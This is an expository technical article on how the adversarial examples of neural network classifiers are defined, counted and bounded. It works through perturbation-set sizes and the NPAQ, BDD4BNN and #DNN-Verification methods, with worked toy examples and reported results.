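# Counting the adversarial examples of a neural network

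## What exactly is counted when adversarial examples are counted?

An adversarial example is an input that a neural network gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the network gets right. In the best-known cases, someone changes the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by too little for the eye to see, and a program that recognised the object now names a different one. Since Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, most research has looked for such inputs, trained networks to resist them, or tried to prove that none exists near a given image. A smaller body of work counts them. Whether one exists near a given image is often predictable, because, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue in *BDD4BNN*, one almost surely does. Two networks that both have adversarial examples near an image may still differ greatly in what share of the nearby inputs they get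 wrong.

### Classifiers and their mistakes

A classifier is a function that assigns one label from a fixed list to every possible input. A neural network does this by computing a score for each label and returning the highest-scoring label. Its input space is the set of all inputs it could receive, meaningful or not. For a network that classifies small grey images, this is every possible grid of grey values, nearly all of which look like static. The network labels these too, so its labels divide the whole input space into regions. The decision boundary is the surface where regions meet and the top two scores tie. An adversarial example lies across this boundary from a nearby input that the network labels correctly.

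The perturbation set of an original input defines its neighbours. It contains every input that qualifies as a small change to the original, for instance every image with at most five altered pixels. The count for a given network depends on which perturbation set is chosen.

"Mistake" also needs a definition, and papers define it differently. Let $f$ be the network, $x_0$ the original input, $x$ a changed input and $c(x)$ the true label of $x$. Some papers call $x$ adversarial when the prediction changes, $f(x) \neq f(x_0)$. Others require the prediction to be wrong, $f(x) \neq c(x)$. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares these two definitions and a hybrid, which checks $f(x)$ against the true label of the original input, $c(x_0)$. The paper tests all three on rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1".

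Suppose a network classifies three-bit inputs, and the right answer is yes exactly when the first two bits are 1. The network has learned a slightly stricter rule and answers yes only when all three bits are 1. It classifies the original input, 111, correctly. Flipping one bit gives 011, 101 or 110, and the network answers no to each. That answer is correct for 011 and 101, so only 110 is a mistake. The input 111 therefore has three adversarial examples if we count changed predictions, but one if we count mistakes. If the network had learned the true rule exactly, these counts would be two and zero.

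The distance to the nearest adversarial example also depends on whether the term means a changed prediction or a mistake. If a network learns a rule over twenty bits when the true rule uses three, the nearest change of prediction is about ten bit flips away on average, but the nearest mistake is at most four flips away, according to the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues.

The definitions also disagree when the network misclassifies the original input. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether a misclassified original with a correctly classified neighbour is itself the adversarial example. A count of changed predictions would include the neighbour, although the network classifies it correctly.

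Both kinds of disagreement disappear if the network labels the original correctly and the true label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out that these conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes. Some authors include the condition on the true label in the definition, a stricter usage that *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes in a footnote. Under the working definition, an adversarial example, or adversarial input, is an input inside a stated perturbation set that the network classifies wrongly although it classifies the original correctly.

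Nobody can inspect millions of altered images, so a counting program normally assumes that they all have the same correct label as the original. This may be wrong for coarse images, where changing five pixels out of a hundred could close the top of a 4 and make it a 9.

### How large a perturbation set is

Adversarial examples can be counted only if the perturbation set is finite. The simplest finite case is a black-and-white image, where the only possible change to a pixel is to flip it. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is close to this case because each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). For an image of $n$ pixels, the number of images that differ from it in exactly $k$ pixels is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$.

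A 10 by 10 binary image has 100 pixels, so flipping at most two of them gives 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible images, including the original. The number grows steeply as more flips are allowed. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) shrank MNIST digits to 10 by 10 and counted adversarial examples in sets of these sizes.

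| Original input | Permitted change | Inputs in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 binary image | at most 2 pixels flipped | 5,051 |
| 10 × 10 binary image | exactly 3 flipped | 161,700 |
| 10 × 10 binary image | exactly 4 flipped | 3,921,225 |
| 10 × 10 binary image | exactly 5 flipped | 75,287,520 |
| 32 × 32 colour image | each value up or down by at most 1 level | $3^{3072} \approx 10^{1466}$ |
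| 32 × 32 colour image | each value up or down by at most 8 levels | $17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$ |
| 32 × 32 colour image | anything at all | $256^{3072} \approx 10^{7398}$ |

The lower rows concern ordinary digital images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers (red, green and blue for each pixel), and in the standard 8-bit format each number is an integer from 0 to 255. Usually, no number may change by more than $r$. If every number is at least $r$ away from both 0 and 255, each has $2r+1$ options, and the set of allowed images has $(2r+1)^{3072}$ members.

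Numbers this large have to be handled as logarithms, because the common 64-bit number format can only hold values up to about $10^{308}$. Dividing one by another then means subtracting exponents. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) reports a region of about $10^{573}$ adversarial inputs for a network trained on 32 by 32 colour images. A region of that size would make up one part in $10^{893}$ of the one-level set in the table. Baluta and colleagues print natural logarithms instead of counts even for much smaller problems, such as a table of personal data with 66 yes-or-no features. On that scale, a difference of only 0.7 means that one count is about twice the other.

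### Inputs that vary continuously

Much of the theory treats an input as a list of real numbers. The scores of most networks vary continuously with the input, so if a network scores a wrong label strictly higher than the right one at some point, it also does so at every point close enough to it. Leaving exact ties aside, the number of adversarial inputs is therefore either zero or infinite, but the volume they fill or the probability of sampling one can still be measured.

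Adversarial examples can be counted if the inputs are restricted to a finite grid. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) works through a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should never fall below zero. Rounded to two decimals, the inputs form a grid of 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, and the network violates the requirement on 8,951 of them, or 87.7 per cent. Rounding to three decimals would multiply both the points and the violations by about a hundred but would hardly change the percentage. The count therefore depends on the grid's resolution, while the percentage approximates the share of the input square on which the network fails, which is a property of the network itself.

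Every input to a running network comes from a finite set. Hardware computes with finite precision, and the main machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) stress in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. A little over a billion of these numbers lie between 0 and 1, but about half of them are smaller than $10^{-19}$. A count over all floating-point inputs would therefore give heavy weight to values near zero and would not approximate volume.

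Rounding can also move the decision boundary. Manino and colleagues show that the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which always increases in exact arithmetic, decreases slightly in 32-bit arithmetic as $x$ goes from 15 to about 15.000003. They add that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many published proofs about networks. An 8-bit image file stores brightness only in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a continuous region may contain adversarial points that no such file can represent.

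### Four quantities

Let $S$ be the perturbation set of an original input $x_0$ with true label $y$, and let $A$ be its adversarial part, the inputs $x$ in $S$ with $f(x) \neq y$. The adversarial count is

$$N = \#A,$$

the number of elements of $A$. It matters to someone who wants to do something with the inputs themselves. Marzari and colleagues, for example, suggest listing the violations of a safety requirement in order to block them or to add them to the training data.

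The adversarial density under the uniform distribution is the share of the set that is adversarial,

$$\rho = \frac{\#A}{\#S} \quad\text{or, for continuous inputs,}\quad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{\mathrm{vol}(S)}.$$

It is the chance that a blind pick from $S$ makes the network fail. Marzari and colleagues call the same ratio the violation rate.

Real disturbances do not pick blindly. If $p$ describes how likely each changed input is, the density under $p$ is

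$$\rho_p = \sum_{x \in A} p(x) \quad\text{or}\quad \rho_p = \int_A p(x)\,dx.$$

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) introduced this integral as a measure of robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same integral under the name probabilistic vulnerability. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) studies the complementary quantity, probabilistic robustness, the chance that the network stays correct. If $p$ matches the conditions in which the network is used, $\rho_p$ is its expected failure rate under those conditions.

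Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that the distribution is rarely known in practice and that the usual choices, uniform or Gaussian noise, are only illustrative. For example, camera noise may be stronger in the dark parts of a picture, and motion blur depends on how fast the object moves. They instead search a family of distributions for the one on which the network does worst. If the family includes distributions that put all their weight on a single input, one adversarial input raises the density to 1. The measure then coincides with worst-case robustness, the property that $S$ contains no adversarial input.

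The last quantity is the distance to the nearest adversarial input,

$$d = \min\{\mathrm{dist}(x_0, x) : f(x) \neq y\},$$

in flipped pixels, brightness levels or whatever unit fits. It is the smallest change an attacker must make. A network is worst-case robust out to radius $r$ exactly when $d > r$. Webb and colleagues find the distance unsatisfying for many purposes, since it conveys little about how common adversarial inputs are.

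The four quantities can rank networks differently. Suppose that the perturbation set for the earlier 10 by 10 image contains all 79,375,496 images within five flips of it. Network P errs on a tenth of the images at exactly five flips and on none closer, while network Q errs on only one image, which is one flip away. For the third quantity, suppose also that noise flips each pixel independently with a probability of 1 per cent, so that fewer than one draw in 1,800 falls outside the set.

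| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial count | 7,528,752 | 1 |
| Density, uniform | 9.5% | about 1 in 79 million |
| Density under 1% pixel noise | 0.03% | 0.37% |
| Distance to the nearest | 5 flips | 1 flip |

Under noise, the network with one adversarial input fails about thirteen times as often as the network with seven and a half million. This is because images at exactly five flips make up 95 per cent of all images within five flips, so they dominate the count and the uniform density, but the noise produces one of them in only about 0.3 per cent of draws. The example is invented and extreme, but whenever $k$ is small compared with the number of pixels, most images within $k$ flips are exactly $k$ flips away.

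### What a method can deliver

An exact count is possible for small or specially built networks. Zhang and colleagues obtain one for binarized neural networks, which can be described completely in logic because their weights and activations take only two values.

A proved bound is the next best thing. It typically relies on a verifier, a program that either proves that a network behaves in a stated way on every input in a region or finds an input on which it does not. The figure of $10^{573}$ from Dimitrov and colleagues is a lower bound proved this way. Their verifier showed that every input in one region is adversarial, so there are at least as many adversarial examples as inputs in that region, but it did not determine how many more lie outside. An upper bound requires a proof that the network makes no mistakes on part of the set.

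Baluta and colleagues' method, with its default settings, has at least an 80 per cent chance of giving an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. For a true count of 1,000, that means an estimate between 556 and 1,800. Plain random sampling gives no such relative guarantee when adversarial inputs are rare. If a million random draws produce no mistakes, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million inputs are adversarial, but the five-flip set above could still contain more than 200 of them.

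## How can adversarial inputs be counted without trying each one?

The direct way to count adversarial inputs is to run the network on every member of the perturbation set and count its errors. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, did this for single-pixel changes. They simplified a medical task, finding the angle of a surgical instrument in an image, to black-and-white pictures of a straight line. The network had to decide whether the line's angle lay between 0 and 40 degrees. For each of 15 combinations of image size and angular step, they trained five networks on every line image their drawing program could produce. All 75 networks classified all of these images correctly. The researchers then flipped each pixel of each image in turn and ran the networks on the results.

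The largest collection used by Kügler and colleagues held 10,998 images of 80 by 80 pixels. Flipping each pixel in turn gave 70,387,200 altered images for each network to classify. Every network made mistakes, but only on lines close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the correct answer changes. Because they tested every flip, Kügler and colleagues could also map how often a flip at each position caused an error. Most of the harmful positions lay away from the line, so those flips had not made the picture ambiguous.

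About 75 million images can be made by flipping exactly five pixels of a 10 by 10 black-and-white original. A computer that checks a million images per second would get through them in 75 seconds. Ten flips would take 200 days, and all $2^{100}$ black-and-white images of that size would take about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years. In a full-size MNIST digit, which has 28 by 28 pixels, five flips already give 2.4 trillion candidates, which would take four weeks to check for a single original. When there are too many candidates to check, a program has to derive the count from the structure of the network.

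### From a network to a formula

NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), a program built by Baluta and colleagues, translates the network into a logical formula whose solutions are the adversarial inputs, then estimates how many solutions the formula has. Logicians call this second step model counting, because a "model" of a formula is an assignment of true or false to its variables that makes the formula true. For instance, the formula "(p or not q) and (q or not p)" is true only when p and q are both true or both false, so it has two models.

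The translation works for binarized neural networks. It builds on a construction by Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), who describe theirs as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. In a binarized network, the signals between neurons and the weights in the internal layers are all +1 or −1. A neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. Each product is +1 if the input matches its weight and −1 otherwise, so if $a$ of the $n$ inputs match, the sum is $2a - n$. The neuron then shifts and rescales this sum using decimal numbers, and outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

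The decimals turn out not to matter. Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three inputs, each with a weight of +1. The neuron adds −2 to the sum, then a normalization step adds 0.37, multiplies by 0.8 and adds 2. The output is +1 if

$$0.8\,(2a - 3 - 2 + 0.37) + 2 \geq 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad a \geq 1.065.$$

Since $a$ is a whole number, this means $a \geq 2$. The neuron outputs +1 precisely when at least two of its three inputs are +1, so the translation is exact. A condition of the form "at least $k$ of these $n$ statements are true" is called a cardinality constraint.

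The choice of label and the perturbation set can also be written as cardinality constraints. The network picks a label by comparing the scores of two labels at a time, and each comparison reduces to a cardinality constraint on the last layer of signals. The perturbation set requires that at most $k$ pixels differ from the original. NPAQ combines these constraints with the requirement that the label be wrong, so an input satisfies all of them if and only if it lies in the perturbation set and the network misclassifies it.

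### A network small enough to check by hand

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has three inputs, five internal neurons and one output. If we write 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, the neurons compute the following conditions.

| Neuron | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | at least two of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are 1 |
| $v_2$ | at least one of $x_1$, not $x_2$, $x_3$ holds |
| $v_3$ | at least one of not $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ holds |
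| $v_4$ | at least one of $x_1$, $x_2$, not $x_3$ holds |
| $v_5$ | at least one of not $x_1$, not $x_2$, $x_3$ holds |
| output $y$ | all five neurons output 1 |

Each of the neurons $v_2$ to $v_5$ excludes one input. For example, $v_2$ outputs 0 only for 010, and $v_5$ only for 110. The neurons $v_2$, $v_3$ and $v_4$ exclude inputs with a single 1, which $v_1$ already excludes. The network therefore gives label 1 to 011, 101 and 111, which are the inputs with at least two 1s other than 110, and label 0 to the other five.

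Suppose the original input is 011, label 1 is correct for it and its neighbours, and at most one bit may be flipped. The perturbation set has four members: 011, 111, 001 and 010. The cardinality constraint for this set is "at most one of $x_1$, not $x_2$ and not $x_3$ holds". Adding the condition $y = 0$ leaves two solutions, 001 and 010, so the adversarial count is 2 and the density is one half.

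### Why the translation must preserve the count

Programs that solve logical formulas take them as a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins variables or their negations by "or". Writing a cardinality constraint directly in this form can require an enormous number of clauses. NPAQ avoids this with a sorting circuit, which takes a row of bits and moves the 1s to the front. At least $k$ of the bits are 1 exactly when the $k$-th place of the sorted row holds a 1. The formula stays small, but it needs extra variables for the sorted bits and the intermediate results.

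These extra variables don't affect whether a solution exists, but they can make a count wrong. Take the constraint that both $x_1$ and $x_3$ are 1, which has one solution. The sorting circuit has two outputs, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the compact version of its clauses only requires that $s_2$ be 0 unless both inputs are 1, and that $s_1$ be 0 unless at least one of them is. Enforcing the constraint by setting $s_2 = 1$ forces $x_1 = x_3 = 1$, but $s_1$ can still be either 0 or 1, so the formula has two solutions instead of one.

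Dividing the total by two would not work in general, because different inputs can leave different numbers of extra variables free. For example, if we use the same clauses but require $s_1 = 1$ instead, so that at least one input bit must be 1, three inputs qualify but the formula has four solutions. The input with both bits equal to 1 appears twice, and the other two appear once.

Projected model counting solves this problem by counting only the distinct settings of the original input variables that appear in some solution. The count is correct if every input that satisfies the original constraint appears in at least one solution of the formula, and every solution of the formula contains such an input. Baluta and colleagues prove that their encoding has both properties and keeps them when several constraints are joined. The published version of their paper calls this relation equicardinality.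 The internal neurons do not cause the same problem, because the input determines all of their outputs.

The formula grows in proportion to the size of the network. NPAQ needed at most about a minute to write one, and the largest it handled had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

### Estimating the number of solutions by random splitting

NPAQ's model counter, ApproxMC3, estimates the number of solutions of such a formula without listing them all. It picks a random group of input variables and requires the number of 1s among them to be even or odd, also chosen at random. This parity condition keeps about half of the solutions, and $m$ independent conditions divide all the solutions into $2^m$ cells of roughly equal size. The counter uses a satisfiability solver (a program that searches for solutions of logical formulas) to list the solutions in one cell, then multiplies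 their number by $2^m$.

The three-input network gives label 0 to five inputs: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 110. If we require $x_1 + x_2$ to be even, three remain (000, 001 and 110), so the estimate is twice that, 6. If the sum has to be odd, two remain and the estimate is 4. Six of the seven groups of input variables we could have used give an estimate of 4 or 6. The group that contains only $x_3$ gives 8 or 2. For every group, the two possible estimates average to the true count of 5.

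Suppose a formula has about 16.8 million solutions. Eighteen parity conditions divide them into 262,144 cells, with an average of 64 solutions each. If the solver finds 70 solutions in the cell it checks, the estimate is 70 × 262,144, or about 18.4 million. The number of conditions needed is not known in advance, but the counter can search for one that leaves few enough solutions in the cell to list.

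The error is limited because, under random parity conditions, whether one solution lands in the cell is independent of whether any other given solution does. The variance of the number of solutions in the cell is therefore no larger than its mean, so with a mean of 64, the standard deviation is at most 8. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of large deviations from the mean, the estimate misses the true count by more than a factor of 1.8 in at most 8 per cent of attempts. The full proof must also account for the search for $m$. Repeating the procedure with fresh conditions and taking the median makes a large error even less likely.

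If $N$ is the true count and $r$ the estimate, the user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the counter guarantees that

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \leq r \leq (1+\varepsilon)\,N\right] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

This holds however rare the solutions are, which is the advantage over plain random sampling. A smaller tolerance takes more computation because the cells must contain more solutions. To get the same 8 per cent bound for a factor of 1.1, an average cell would need about 1,500 solutions instead of 64. Baluta and colleagues measured the extra time on three formulas about a network that predicts income from 66 binary features. With $\varepsilon$ lowered from 0.8 to 0.1, counting took 16 times as long on average, but the estimates changed by no more than about 10 per cent. On these formulas, at least, the estimates seem to have been much more accurate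 than the guarantee required.

### How hard counting is in theory

Counting the inputs on which a binarized network behaves in a given way is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle when each proposed solution is easy to check, such as counting the ways to colour a map with four colours so that no neighbours match. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

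The proof turns an arbitrary logical formula into a network. A clause with three terms is true when at least one term is true, and a binarized neuron can compute this. A final neuron outputs 1 if all the clause neurons output 1. The network then outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula, so a fast method for counting these inputs would also count the models of any formula quickly. The three-input example has this structure, since $v_2$ to $v_5$ are all clauses of three terms.

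Counting solutions can be hard even when it is obvious that one exists. A formula without negations always has a solution, because we can set every variable to true. Yet counting the solutions of such formulas remains intractable, as Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) point out in their survey of the field, *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*.

Estimating the count is also hard. An estimate with a guaranteed relative error must be zero when there are no solutions and above zero when there is at least one, so producing it also determines whether a solution exists. NPAQ uses a satisfiability solver for this. Such solvers can take exponentially long in the worst case, but they are often fast in practice.

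These results concern the worst case and matter less for small perturbation sets than the term "#P-hard" suggests. If the number of flips is fixed at five, the number of candidates grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of pixels. This growth is steep but not exponential, and for small images all the candidates can still be listed. The hardness applies fully when the number of permitted flips grows with the image or when any input is allowed.

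### What NPAQ counted

Baluta and colleagues trained four binarized networks on their 10 by 10 versions of the MNIST digits. The shallowest network has a single internal layer of 100 neurons and classifies 76 per cent of the test images correctly. The largest has internal layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons and reaches 88 per cent. They drew 30 test images at random and ran NPAQ on each image for every network and each of four sizes of change, which made 480 counting problems. They gave each problem one processor core, 4 gigabytes of memory and up to 24 hours, and kept the default settings, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$.

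| Pixels flipped | One internal layer: average count | Share of the set | Three internal layers: average count | Share of the set | Three internal layers: runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 2 | 561 | 11.10% | 664 | 13.15% | 0 of 30 |
| exactly 3 | 26,631 | 16.47% | 25,917 | 16.03% | 1 of 30 |
| exactly 4 | 685,415 | 17.48% | 830,129 | 21.17% | 4 of 30 |
| exactly 5 | 16,765,457 | 22.27% | 29,138,314 | 38.70% | 17 of 30 |

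Parts of the paper use the phrase "up to" $k$ flips, but the printed percentages match images with exactly three, four or five flips. For the network with one internal layer, the 16,765,457 adversarial inputs in the five-flip row are 22.27 per cent of the 75,287,520 images at exactly five flips, as printed. They would be 21.12 per cent of the 79,375,496 images within five flips. The preprint and the conference version give the same counts. Adding up this network's four rows gives about 17.5 million adversarial inputs within five flips, or 22.0 per cent of all images in that range.

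NPAQ finished all 30 runs for the network with one internal layer. For the network with three, the average at five flips covers only the 13 images on which NPAQ finished, and these may not be typical. The average over all 30 could be anywhere from 17 per cent, if the other 17 images had no adversarial inputs, to 73 per cent, if every altered version of them were adversarial. The jump from 21 to 39 per cent between four and five flips is larger than for any other network in the experiment, and the selection of images may explain part of it.

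A random sample of test images should include some that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered, about one in four for the least accurate network. These images have no adversarial examples under the working definition, but the published averages do not separate them from the rest.

The estimates are coarse. For an image with a true density of 22 per cent, the guarantee allows estimates from 12 to 40 per cent, and up to a fifth of runs may fall outside that range. The four networks' average counts at the same number of flips differ by less than the permitted factor of 1.8. Plain random sampling would have been more precise at these densities. With 10,000 random images from the set, the usual 95 per cent margin of error at 22 per cent is less than one percentage point.

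The perturbation sets that Baluta and colleagues tested were probably small enough to check one image at a time. They describe such sets as too large for this, which is true for larger images or more flips. Their largest network has about 51,000 weights, so running it on all 75 million perturbed images at five flips takes roughly four trillion additions, which an ordinary processor can do in minutes. NPAQ failed to finish the same task within a day for more than half of the images tested.

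The method is more impressive on other problems that Baluta and colleagues studied in the same paper, such as trojan attacks. In a trojan attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen label whenever a fixed pattern of pixels, the trigger, appears in the image. Cutting the connection from $x_2$ to $v_1$ in the three-input network has a similar effect. If the trigger is $x_3 = 1$ and the attacker wants label 0, the number of inputs that contain the trigger and get label 0 rises from one (001) to two (001 and 011).

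For the digit networks, the trigger leaves 96 pixels free, so there are $2^{96}$ possible images, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, too many for any computer to list. The digit networks and the income formulas, which range over $2^{66}$ inputs, together gave 96 problems, and NPAQ finished 91 of them within 24 hours. In one case, a network gave the attacker's label to 78 per cent of the test images with the trigger, but to only 0.19 per cent of all possible images with it, which is still about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ images.

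Therefore, neither the size of the set nor the share of solutions in it determines how long NPAQ takes. Network depth seems to matter more. NPAQ failed to finish 31 of 1,056 problems, and 27 of those involved the network with three internal layers. Nearly all of the running time goes into the model counter, so a better counter would extend the method without changing the translation. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2020) have offered formulas from the project as a public benchmark that developers can use to test counters.

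### Exact counts from decision diagrams

Zhang and colleagues replaced the estimate with an exact count. Their program, BDD4BNN, represents the network as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one input variable at a time. Each test has one arrow for 1 and another for 0, and every path ends at "yes" or "no". The program stores identical parts of the chart only once, so a diagram can describe an enormous set of inputs in little space if the set is regular enough.

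For the condition "at least two of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are 1", the diagram has one question about $x_1$, two about $x_2$ (one for each value of $x_1$), and one about $x_3$, which is reached only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. We can count the solutions from the bottom up. The question about $x_3$ has one solution, $x_3 = 1$. At the question about $x_2$ that follows $x_1 = 1$, the answer 1 leads straight to "yes" with $x_3$ free, which gives two solutions, and the answer 0 leads to the question about $x_3$, which adds one more. At the question about $x_2$ that follows $x_1 = 0$, only the answer 1 can lead to "yes", through the question about $x_3$, so there is one solution. The total is 3 + 1 = 4, and we count the solutions at each question only once.

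The count takes little computation because the work depends on the number of questions in the diagram, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a constraint "at least $k$ of $n$", the number of questions is at most proportional to $k(n-k)$. They build a diagram for each neuron's constraint and combine these layer by layer into diagrams for the whole network. The diagram for the complete three-input network, which has five internal neurons, has only three questions. The network gives label 1 when $x_3$ is 1 and at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is also 1.

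BDD4BNN makes one diagram per label, restricted to the perturbation set $S$. Every input in $S$ belongs to the diagram of the label that the network gives it, so these diagrams divide $S$ among the labels. If $S_y$ is the part with the correct label $y$, the adversarial count is

$$N = \#S - \#S_y.$$

For the original 011 with one permitted flip, $S$ has four members and the network labels two of them correctly (011 and 111), so $N = 2$, as before. The diagrams of the other labels show how many adversarial inputs the network assigns to each wrong label. For altered images of a 4, this would give the number that the network classifies as a 9, as a 7 and so on. The program can also enlarge the perturbation set step by step to find the largest number of permitted flips for which the network makes no mistakes, without rebuilding the whole network's diagrams from scratch for each new set.

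Zhang and colleagues report that BDD4BNN ran between 5 and 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ's approximate model-counting approach. BDD4BNN handled networks with up to four internal blocks (groups of layers that end in a binary signal), 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, enough for a full-size black-and-white MNIST digit. An earlier program that also used decision diagrams treated the network as a black box and learned the diagram by querying it. That program could handle only networks with about 64 inputs and five hidden neurons.

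The size of the diagrams can depend strongly on the order in which they test the variables, and finding the best order is itself a hard computational problem. When a network mixes its inputs irregularly, few parts of the diagram are identical, and the saving from merging them disappears. BDD4BNN raised the number of inputs from NPAQ's 100 to 784, but its limit of 200 hidden neurons is half the number in the largest network that Baluta and colleagues tried.

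### Larger networks

*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of this work, renames the program BNNQuanalyst and concentrates on speed. The program tracks which signals can occur at each layer, given the perturbation set, so it doesn't have to represent impossible ones. It also combines each layer's constraints in halves and spreads the work over several processor cores. On average, it was hundreds of times as fast as the approximate counter. The largest networks were about the same size as before, with 12 layers in the four internal blocks, 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs. The faster construction thus helped with difficult networks and large perturbation sets but did not make exact counting practical for networks of ordinary size.

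*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests a threshold instead of counting, so that it can handle larger networks. Its program, PROVERO, checks whether a property holds for less than a chosen share of the inputs, for example whether fewer than one in a thousand altered images are adversarial. The user sets the confidence level of the result. PROVERO needs only the network's outputs, not its weights, so the network need not be binarized and can be much larger. Each test shows only whether the share is above or below the threshold, so the user has to repeat it with other thresholds to get a closer estimate.

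Cardinality constraints can't represent the neurons of a standard network. Each neuron's weights are decimal numbers of different sizes, so its output depends on which inputs are active, not just on how many match their weights. A logical formula would have to reproduce the arithmetic bit by bit. When researchers treat the inputs as continuous, they have to compute a volume instead of a count.

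## How can the adversarial share of a continuous region be bounded by proof?

A standard neural network takes real numbers as input, so its adversarial inputs fill a volume. A program can bound their share of the perturbation set by cutting the set into boxes, where a box sets a range of values for each number in the input. If a verifier proves that the network is wrong throughout some boxes, their share of the set's volume is a lower bound. If it proves that the network is right throughout others, the share outside those boxes is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the share taken up by boxes that the verifier could not settle.

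Marzari and colleagues named the general problem #DNN-Verification (DNN stands for deep neural network). It starts from a network $\mathcal{N}$, a condition $\mathcal{P}$ that defines a region of inputs and a condition $\mathcal{Q}$ that describes a wrong output. The task is to find the size of the set

$$\Gamma = \{x \mid \mathcal{P}(x) \text{ and } \mathcal{Q}(\mathcal{N}(x))\}.$$

For an image classifier, $\mathcal{P}$ would define the perturbation set, and $\mathcal{Q}$ would hold when a wrong label has the highest score. Marzari and colleagues define the size of the adversarial set as a count of rounded inputs, but they work with the adversarial share of the region, which hardly depends on the rounding.

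### Splitting until every part is settled

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues runs a verifier twice on each box, once to look for a wrong output and once to look for a correct one. If the verifier finds only one kind, every input in the box gives that kind of output. If it finds both, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the procedure on each half.

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1. Let the margin $m$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, and suppose that

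$$m(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - 0.5 + \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 + 0.25).$$

The last term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The original input is (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.25, and the perturbation set is the whole square. The formula equals the larger of $x_1 - 0.25$ and $x_2 - 0.5$, so the network is wrong exactly when $x_1 < 0.25$ and $x_2 < 0.5$, which is one eighth of the square. Splitting computes this share in three cuts.

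| Cut | What the verifier settles | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing, the square is mixed | 0% | 100% |
| whole square at $x_1 = 0.5$ | right half is correct | 0% | 50% |
| left half at $x_2 = 0.5$ | upper left quarter is correct | 0% | 25% |
| lower left quarter at $x_1 = 0.25$ | left part is wrong, right part is correct | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Ties occur only on the edges of the boxes, which have no area. The bounds meet because the decision boundary happens to run along the cuts. If it ran along the diagonal of the square, some boxes would be mixed, containing inputs from both sides, however small the boxes were. A grid of 128 by 128 boxes would have 128 mixed boxes, and the bounds would be 0.8 percentage points apart. Each time the gap was halved, the number of mixed boxes would double.

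The verifier may also fail to prove that a box is uniform when it is. Interval arithmetic bounds a network's output with the least computation, by replacing every number in the calculation with a range. In the right half of the square, $x_2 - 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the ReLU term between 0 and 1.25, so interval arithmetic puts the margin between −0.5 and 1.75, although the true margin there never falls below 0.25. The estimate is poor because the calculation treats the two occurrences of $x_2$ as if they could vary separately. The error shrinks as the box gets smaller, and three more cuts divide the right half into four boxes that can each be proved correct.

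Marzari and colleagues ran the exact algorithm on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With two inputs, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours on any network. They also prove that the problem is #P-hard.

### Following one random path

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same paper, follows a single random path through the tree of boxes. At each step, it draws sample points, cuts the box so that about half of the errors it found lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. Once the exact algorithm can handle the remaining box in a fraction of a second, CountingProVe measures the volume of errors there and doubles it once for every cut.

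In the two-input example, the best first cut is at $x_1 = 0.125$. Each side then contains errors covering one sixteenth of the square, so doubling either side's share gives the correct total of one eighth. A bad cut at $x_1 = 0.5$ puts all the errors on the left, so the estimate is either one quarter or zero, which still average one eighth.

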